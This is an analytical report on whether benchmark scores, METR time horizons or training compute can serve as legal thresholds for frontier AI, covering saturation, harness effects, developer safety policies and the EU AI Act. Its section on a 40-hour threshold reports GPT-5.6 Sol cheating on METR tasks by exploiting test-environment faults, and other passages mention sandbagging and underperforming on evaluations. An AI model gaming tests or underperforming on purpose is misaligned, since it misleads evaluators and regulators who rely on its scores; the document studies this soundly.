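A developer can train a model for a type of question without seeing the actual questions. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a researcher's private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a Witness game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but it doesn't show that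 Anthropic did this. Private questions are still useful because they make it unlikely that a high score comes from memorised answers.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly, but two of their examples suggest that this isn't enough. LiveBench, which is regularly updated to prevent contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 out of 1 because its five best models were within about 1 point of each other. Their scores had stagnated at only about 79%. LiveCodeBench, which is also regularly updated, had an index of 0.77. New questions of the same difficulty prevent memorisation, but they don't separate models of similar strength. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the top five models were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22.

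### How easy questions lose information

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a mathematical model of this process. A question is informative, in their model, only if its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models. All of those models solve a much easier question and none solves a much harder one, so neither question shows which is better. If a question has difficulty θ and the best models have ability c, its information is:

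d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal and falls as they move apart. The number z, between 0 and 1, measures how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The test's validity, B, is the weighted sum of d over all questions, and the random error in a score is proportional to 1/B.

Esposito and Zhang do not specify the form of φ. Suppose that φ(x) = exp(−x²) and that a test has three equally weighted questions, with difficulties 1, 2 and 3, and that no question has leaked.

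| Ability of best models | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question | Validity B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

As ability rises from 2 to 4, validity falls to less than a quarter, and the random error becomes about 4.5 times as large. The hard question then supplies 95% of the remaining information. If that question has half leaked (z = 0.5), validity falls further, to 0.20.

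The example also shows that a very hard test can at first become more informative as models improve, since validity rises between ability 1 and 2. Esposito and Zhang assume in their later equations that better models always reduce validity. ARC-AGI-3 is a counterexample, because every leading model scored below 1% when it launched, and the test separated them clearly only later.

A more important limitation for legal thresholds is that the model measures only how well a test ranks the best current AI models. If a law marks a fixed dangerous ability at level 2, the medium question still helps distinguish an AI model at 1.8 from one at 2.2, even when the best have reached 4. The loss of information that Esposito and Zhang describe is therefore mainly a problem for a law that aims to cover the leading models. For a law about a fixed ability, leaks and training aimed at the test are bigger problems.

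They expect the cost of replacement questions to rise faster and faster, because only a few experts can write questions that the best models fail. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. People who did the hardest quarter of its tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest quarter. The gap shows that harder tasks pay more, but it doesn't measure how the cost of a benchmark grows as models improve.

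Esposito and Zhang also argue that hard questions are less likely to leak than easy ones, because they circulate less widely. The *BenchChecker* results for coding tests suggest otherwise, since scores fell more on the harder problems after correction for leaks. Esposito and Zhang's advice doesn't depend on this claim. They recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing who runs the test, how experts write the questions, and when old questions will be retired.

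### When the test itself changes

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The revision reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different sets of problems, but errors can't account for most of the rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the whole benchmark, and a model had wrongly lost the point on every one, correcting them would have raised its score from 5% to only 47%.

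Such a revision could, however, change whether a law covers a model near its threshold, even if the model and the law stay the same. Suppose a model solved 30 of the original 50 problems, a score of 60%, and the revision only deleted seven problems. If the model had failed all seven, its score would rise to 30 out of 43, or 70%. If it had received credit for all seven, its score would fall to 23 out of 43, or 53%. A law with a 65% threshold would cover the model in the first case but not in the second.

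A statute could specify one version of the test, but regulators would then have to keep using answers known to be wrong. If it referred to the current version instead, Epoch AI could change the legal threshold without a vote in the legislature. Scores are also uncertain because the test has so few problems. By the formula given earlier, a score near 70% on 43 problems has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

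### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both scores came from the test's semi-private set. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games in this set, but developers' servers process them during testing.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the official harness and had to work out the game again each time. The oldest moves were also dropped once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

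A regulator could reasonably choose either harness. A common harness makes it easier to compare developers, but a model's danger depends on what people can do with it, and OpenAI's customers can use the same features. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet would allow general settings that are available to all customers, but not a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts that developers may then use different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost. That works for a public ranking, but under a statute someone would have to decide which settings count as general.

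The law could instead use the highest score that anyone can obtain, but developers would then find it hard to know whether it covers them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report scoring about 99% on the public games with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, then used the stronger Fable 5 to replay the games on which Opus scored below 80, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the score, and the public games are easier to prepare for than the hidden ones, but the gap from Opus 4.8's official score of 1.5% is still large. Outsiders could therefore push a model over a legal threshold months after its release without changing the model.

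Even if a law specified the harness, the score would still depend on the reasoning setting, which determines how long the model works on each step. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so a law with a 50% threshold would also need to specify the setting.

Published scores can also change within hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that the FrontierMath score OpenAI gave for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Under a law that relied on these published scores and covered models at 80% or more, Fable 5.1 would have been covered, then exempt, then covered again. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run.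 A regulator could avoid this problem by running the test itself, but it would still have to choose the settings.

### Compared with the pace of legislation

The EU AI Act shows how long a law can take to become enforceable. The EU adopted it in June 2024, its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Adoption to enforcement took about 26 months, after three years of negotiation. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 each took only 14 months to rise from 5% or less to more than 90%.

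If a legislature had adopted a threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and followed the same 26-month timetable, enforcement would have begun in July 2027, a year after the best model passed 92%. No model had reached 50% in May 2025, but many probably will have by July 2027. Humanity's Last Exam would have done better. If its best score keeps rising at the average rate so far, it will be just under 80% in March 2027, 26 months after the exam's release. Past scores are a poor basis for such a forecast, though, because scores can jump suddenly, as they have on ARC-AGI-3.

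Some laws take effect much sooner. California adopted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025, and it came into force in January 2026. A short delay makes the threshold less likely to be out of date on the first day, but a law normally has to work for years afterwards. Older tests could be short-lived too. SuperGLUE, a language test from 2019, was meant to be harder than its predecessor, but Esposito and Zhang note that models surpassed the human score on it within 18 months.

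### Linked scales as a longer-lasting measure

One reply is that a law should rely on several tests instead of one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, and Epoch can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. The index uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is:

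score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Since only the differences between C and D matter, Epoch AI sets the scale by giving reference models fixed values.

Models that took both an old and a new test make it possible to place the two tests on the same scale. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 100, and both it and a harder test have a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the easy test and scored 73%, which gives it an ability of 110. Model Y scored 95% on the easy test, which gives it an ability of 130, and 50% on the hard one, so the hard test's difficulty must also be 130. Model Z took only the hard test and scored 73%, which gives it an ability of 140. Z is therefore 30 points above X on the scale, although the two never took the same test.

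The index solves the ceiling problem as long as someone keeps writing harder tests. A threshold of 135 keeps its place on the scale even after the easy test is useless for the best models. It also reduces the influence of any one leaked or badly marked test.

However, it allows a model's score to change without a new test of that model. Suppose a correction to the easy test lowers Y's score from 95% to 88%. Y's ability falls from 130 to 120, and so does the hard test's difficulty, because Y scored 50% on it. Z's ability then drops from 140 to 130, below the threshold of 135, even though nobody has retested Z or changed any of its answers.

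A real index draws on many models and tests, so one correction would usually have a smaller effect. But the example shows that such a scale is weakest near the ceiling, where scores measure ability poorly. A fall from 95% to 88% moved Y by 10 points, while an equal fall from 50% to 43% would have moved it by only about 3. A link that relies on scores near the ceiling can therefore shift a lot after a small correction.

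A legislature could limit these changes by keeping the difficulty estimates for old tests constant and estimating difficulty only for new ones, but any errors in the old estimates would remain. It could also decide each model's status from the edition of the index in force when the model was released, so that later revisions would not affect that status. But companies could then face different duties for equally capable models released a few months apart.

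The choice of harness also remains a problem. If ARC-AGI-3 were the hard test in the example, Astra's score of 62.7% would put it 5 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% would put it 69 points above. The scale offers no basis for choosing between these scores. Using it also means assuming that one number can summarise a model's abilities, which would be badly wrong for Cognizant's puzzle solver and may be wrong for a model with unusual skill in one dangerous field.

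Even on a linked scale, more and more models would pass a fixed score, so a law aimed at the few strongest models would still need a higher threshold from time to time.

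## METR's time horizon and developers' own danger thresholds

Some AI developers already use capability thresholds to decide how to protect their models. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has "High" and "Critical" levels for several kinds of dangerous ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. When a model might have crossed one of these thresholds, the company has to decide what to do even if its tests no longer give a clear answer, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

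### Ruling an ability in or out

A few successes under controlled conditions can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one takes a longer argument. Evaluators choose a task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, make a serious attempt to get the model to do it, and observe that it fails. The task is usually easier than the dangerous activity itself. For example, a model that can't repair a small program can't take over the work of an AI laboratory.

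This argument works only if models fail the test, and once a test is saturated, they rarely do. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. 95% of dangerous models would pass their test, but only 10% of harmless ones would. If the model fails, the probability of danger drops to about 1%. If it passes, the probability rises to 70%. A year later, better training lets 90% of harmless models pass the same test. A pass now raises the probability only from 20% to 21%, and a failure lowers it only to 11%. A high score on the old test is therefore not proof of danger, but the evaluators no longer have grounds for calling the model safe.

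Even a failure on a hard test is weak evidence if the harness was poor or the model was sandbagging.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, a measure meant to have no fixed ceiling, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

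METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and gives them generally the same instructions as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.

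METR then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

This is the same type of curve as in Epoch AI's index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals H, and a is again the slope. The 80% horizon is (ln 4)/a doublings shorter than H. With a slope of 0.7, that is about two doublings, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

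The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. A model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

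Equal multiples of time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale. A legislator therefore can't assume that a model with a 20-hour time horizon is halfway to a danger that begins at 40 hours.

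### Where the scale ran out

In late 2025, the time horizon could still help to rule out a danger. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was less than a working day. METR also considered how similar the model was to its predecessors, and concluded that it was a low-risk improvement on them.

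In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people an estimated 8 hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. A law with a 3-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 under the old suite and covered it under the new one.

By May, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one would still solve at least four of them 19% of the time. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours on this suite is unreliable.

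METR (2026) reported in March that, for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves to the results would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, made little difference for most models but cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. METR traced the drop to the model's high scores on one group of tasks, RE-Bench, which could reflect either leaked answers or unusual skill at that kind of work.

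### A legal line at 40 hours

Suppose a law covers every model with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours, about one working week. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

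| Model and treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% interval | Estimate above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | none given | yes |

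METR considers none of the three time horizon values for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. In a law, however, this would reward developers for models that cheat, since each detected attempt lowers the score and makes the extra duties less likely to apply. The score may also be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success could overstate a model's ability, since it may find a loophole in a task far too hard for it to solve properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating left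 METR with no data on several of the long tasks it needed most.

The law would also have to determine who bears the risk of an uncertain estimate. If it applied only when the whole interval was above 40 hours, it would cover neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.6 Sol under either scoring method with a published interval. If it applied whenever the interval reached 40 hours, it would cover both models in every case. The second rule would suit a screening trigger better than a ban on release.

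METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the leading models close to the imagined threshold. If the margin of error is still a factor of two either way, as METR often found with the earlier suite, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. At the reported rate, models would take about seven months to go from 20 hours to 80.

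### What developers used instead of scores

When a developer can't rule out a danger from a model's scores, it can treat the threshold as crossed. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level, and on 1 September it classified the model at that level. The precaution allowed OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before it knew whether a model had crossed the threshold.

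A law could adopt the same approach by covering every model whose developer can't show that the model lacks a listed ability. This would catch dangerous models that a fixed score might miss. But as tests saturated, developers would find it harder to get harmless models exempted, so the law would cover more models even if the number of dangerous ones did not grow.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used other evidence to rule out OpenAI's "Critical" level of self-improvement. The long-term trend and other benchmark results shared by OpenAI suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so METR didn't expect it to make fully automated AI research possible. This argument works only while evaluators have good reason to think that the competing models are below the threshold. It also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have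 blocked conclusions about risk that relied on unpublished information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its next level of autonomy in previous models, so those tests were no longer decisive. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Researchers who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that tests don't reveal. But they also work for the company whose product they are judging, and outsiders can't replicate their assessments the way they can rerun a benchmark.

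Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard such a judgement can be even with far more evidence. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would cross this threshold when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems developing better AI systems.) In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold. It gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff to examine the claim.

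METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models it hasn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval spans 2, even this unusually detailed set of scores couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold.

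METR also used informal polls and interviews, in which employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This estimate does not establish that the company's progress has doubled, because employees may overestimate their gains, and someone who writes code much faster can still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, in a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

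Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Public benchmarks avoid this conflict because anyone can run them without a company having to reveal its research methods.

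Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A law that tests each model separately would not take the second kind of judgement into account.

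OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on its internal research tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% for those that involved writing code to run models for users.

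The leading models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, but in these results, agents at OpenAI don't quite reach 50% on tasks of two to four hours. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, because tests with automatic scoring favour tidy tasks over messy ones.

His criticism is partly right, and METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. But the two sets of hours aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who already knows the code, a task that takes the employee three hours might take METR's contractor much longer. OpenAI's figures are a closer measure of the danger that a threshold for automated research is meant to detect, but only OpenAI can produce them, and if high figures triggered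 legal duties, it would have a reason to report low ones.

Another substitute for scores is a trial in which researchers give some participants access to an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare their work. This directly measures the model's practical effect, including the mistakes people make when they use it. METR's 2025 trial with programmers found no significant gain in productivity. But such trials can take months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the results are ready.

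### Can harder tests restore an upper limit?

There is a serious argument that soon no fixed test will be able to place an upper limit on the best models' abilities. To rule out an ability, evaluators need tasks that the models fail. As models improve, those tasks must become longer or more specialised, and therefore more expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, raising a test's ceiling from 16 to 64 hours gains only about seven months, and the evaluators may spend much of that time writing the tasks. On this view, by the middle of 2027, tests from 2026 or earlier may be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

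One reply is that long tasks needn't be so expensive to produce. Some people who have written tasks that take around 20 hours to complete found them fairly easy to write. Designers of other benchmarks could also record how long people take on their tasks, so that METR wouldn't have to time every task itself. This would increase the supply of tasks, but it would do little to help test models on work whose quality a program can't judge.

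Another proposal is to test models on problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. There are no answers to leak, and evaluators can give a new set to all current models at once. But each problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution. Solving one is strong evidence of a model's ability, but failing to solve it is weak evidence that the model is safe, since human experts have failed too.

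Harder tests have worked for limited periods. When METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. The margin is still wide, but the change gives a much firmer basis for saying what the model can't do.

Another example is the set of cyber ranges used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These are simulated computer networks in which a model has to complete a long series of steps, and in spring 2026 they still distinguished the leading models from one another. The format helps because evaluators can count the steps a model completes. If two models average 10 and 20 steps on a 30-step range without ever finishing, a pass-or-fail score would be zero for both, but the step count shows which is stronger and how far each is from the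 end. If a model never finishes despite many well-run attempts, evaluators have some reason to doubt that it could break into a similar real network unaided. Once models regularly finish a range, evaluators can no longer draw that conclusion from it, and the institute has to build a harder range.

The latest METR update also includes work that has no automatic score. In one task, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators need evidence of failures like these to rule out fully automated research.

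These results may not hold for long. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An evaluator can use such results to make decisions about current models and then write a harder task. A statute that relied on them would need to specify who sits on the panel of judges and where the bar is, and panels could still disagree about whether the law covers a model near the bar.

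## The EU AI Act: capability in principle, training compute in practice

The EU AI Act also imposes extra duties based on what a model can do. Its top category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Providers, the Act's term for companies that develop such models and put them on the market, must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. In practice, a model usually enters the category because its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But crossing that threshold only creates a presumption about capability, which a provider can challenge, and the Act gives benchmarks a role alongside training compute.

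### What Article 51 requires

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which must be evaluated with suitable technical tools, including "indicators and benchmarks". A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute appears only in the article's second paragraph, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

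Under the Act's definition, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

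A relative standard is especially sensitive to saturation. Suppose the Commission treated every model within 10 points of the best score as one of the most advanced. On ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, would fall well short. On an old test where the best model scores 96%, every model above 86% would qualify, including many that are much weaker on harder tasks. Leaked test questions could also shrink the qualifying group by inflating the best score.

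Using less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP does not exempt a model. If it matches the most advanced models, it still meets the legal criterion, and under the guidelines its provider has the extra duties from the moment it does. However, until the Commission adopts further rules, only compute triggers the duty to notify the Commission. The developer of a small but very strong model could have legal duties without crossing any numerical threshold, because no benchmark score currently has an automatic legal effect.

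### Calculating the compute of Llama 3.1 405B

Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

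C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR arrives at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. It is nearly four times the threshold.

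A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by the running time in seconds, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. One example in the guidelines is an image model trained for 200,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and 50% utilisation, its training took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

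Either estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. An error of that size wouldn't change whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, but a provider that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. Compute thresholds are subject to measurement error too, although providers can reduce it by keeping better records.

The Commission expects providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep monitoring their compute in case later training raises the total above the threshold.

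### How a provider can rebut the presumption

Under Article 52, a provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence, and strongly advises providers to include details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have a better chance than Llama 3.1 405B.

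The provider has to supply the evidence, and its extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider can't rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

A benchmark score can therefore already affect whether the law covers a model, but a saturated test does little to help a provider show that its model is well behind the best one. Suppose the provider's model scores 93% on an old test and the best model scores 96%. On a newer test, the scores are 20% and 60%. The provider has good reason to submit the newer result, which shows a large gap, but it also has reason to choose tests its model does badly on or to run them with a poor harness. Leaked answers would work against the provider, because they make its model look stronger.

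The Commission can check such claims itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A provider that notifies the Commission before training has no scores yet, so it has to submit the kind of forecast that Heim and Koessler distrust. The guidelines partly address this. If the facts change substantially after the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

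### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also add a model that used less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it under the Act. Annex XIII contains the criteria for this decision. In Heim and Koessler's summary, they are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
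- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users there
- the number of registered end users

The Commission weighs these criteria together and does not require a minimum score on any test. Since it can act on a model's impact as well as its capabilities, a less capable model with a very large number of users might also qualify.

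When the Commission designates a model in this way, the duties begin once it informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give a required notification, and it may fine that provider.

Designation is the Act's main way of covering models that achieve a lot with little compute, but it depends on someone noticing the model first. If a developer publishes a model's files and the Commission designates it three months later, a duty to protect those files from theft no longer achieves much.

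### The benchmarks that the Commission has yet to add

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for an "initial threshold". The legislators wanted the threshold to change with technology and to be supplemented by benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Article 51 lets the Commission make both changes through delegated acts, which it can adopt without proposing a new law.

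Under the recital, thresholds and benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of how general and capable a model is and how much systemic risk it poses. A badly contaminated or saturated test would not meet this standard, so if the Commission adds benchmarks, it will also need a way to retire them.

The Commission has been slow to use its power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. If those are the criteria in Annex XIII, the Commission chose to review the threshold before developing the alternatives to it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had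 not committed to one.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists no change to the compute threshold, and the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. There is also no sign of a delegated act changing the figure, so 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP appears to still be in force in late 2026.

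### The reasons for choosing compute

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They compare compute and capability evaluations on six properties:

| Property | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Crudely | More closely, but still imperfectly |
| Is easy to measure | Yes, from the training plan or hardware records | No, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate |
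| Is hard to circumvent | Yes, since less compute generally means a weaker model | No, since a developer can choose its tests or underperform on them |
| Is available before training | Yes | Only as an unreliable forecast |
| Allows outside checks | Yes, through cloud providers | With difficulty, since evaluators need more access and expertise |
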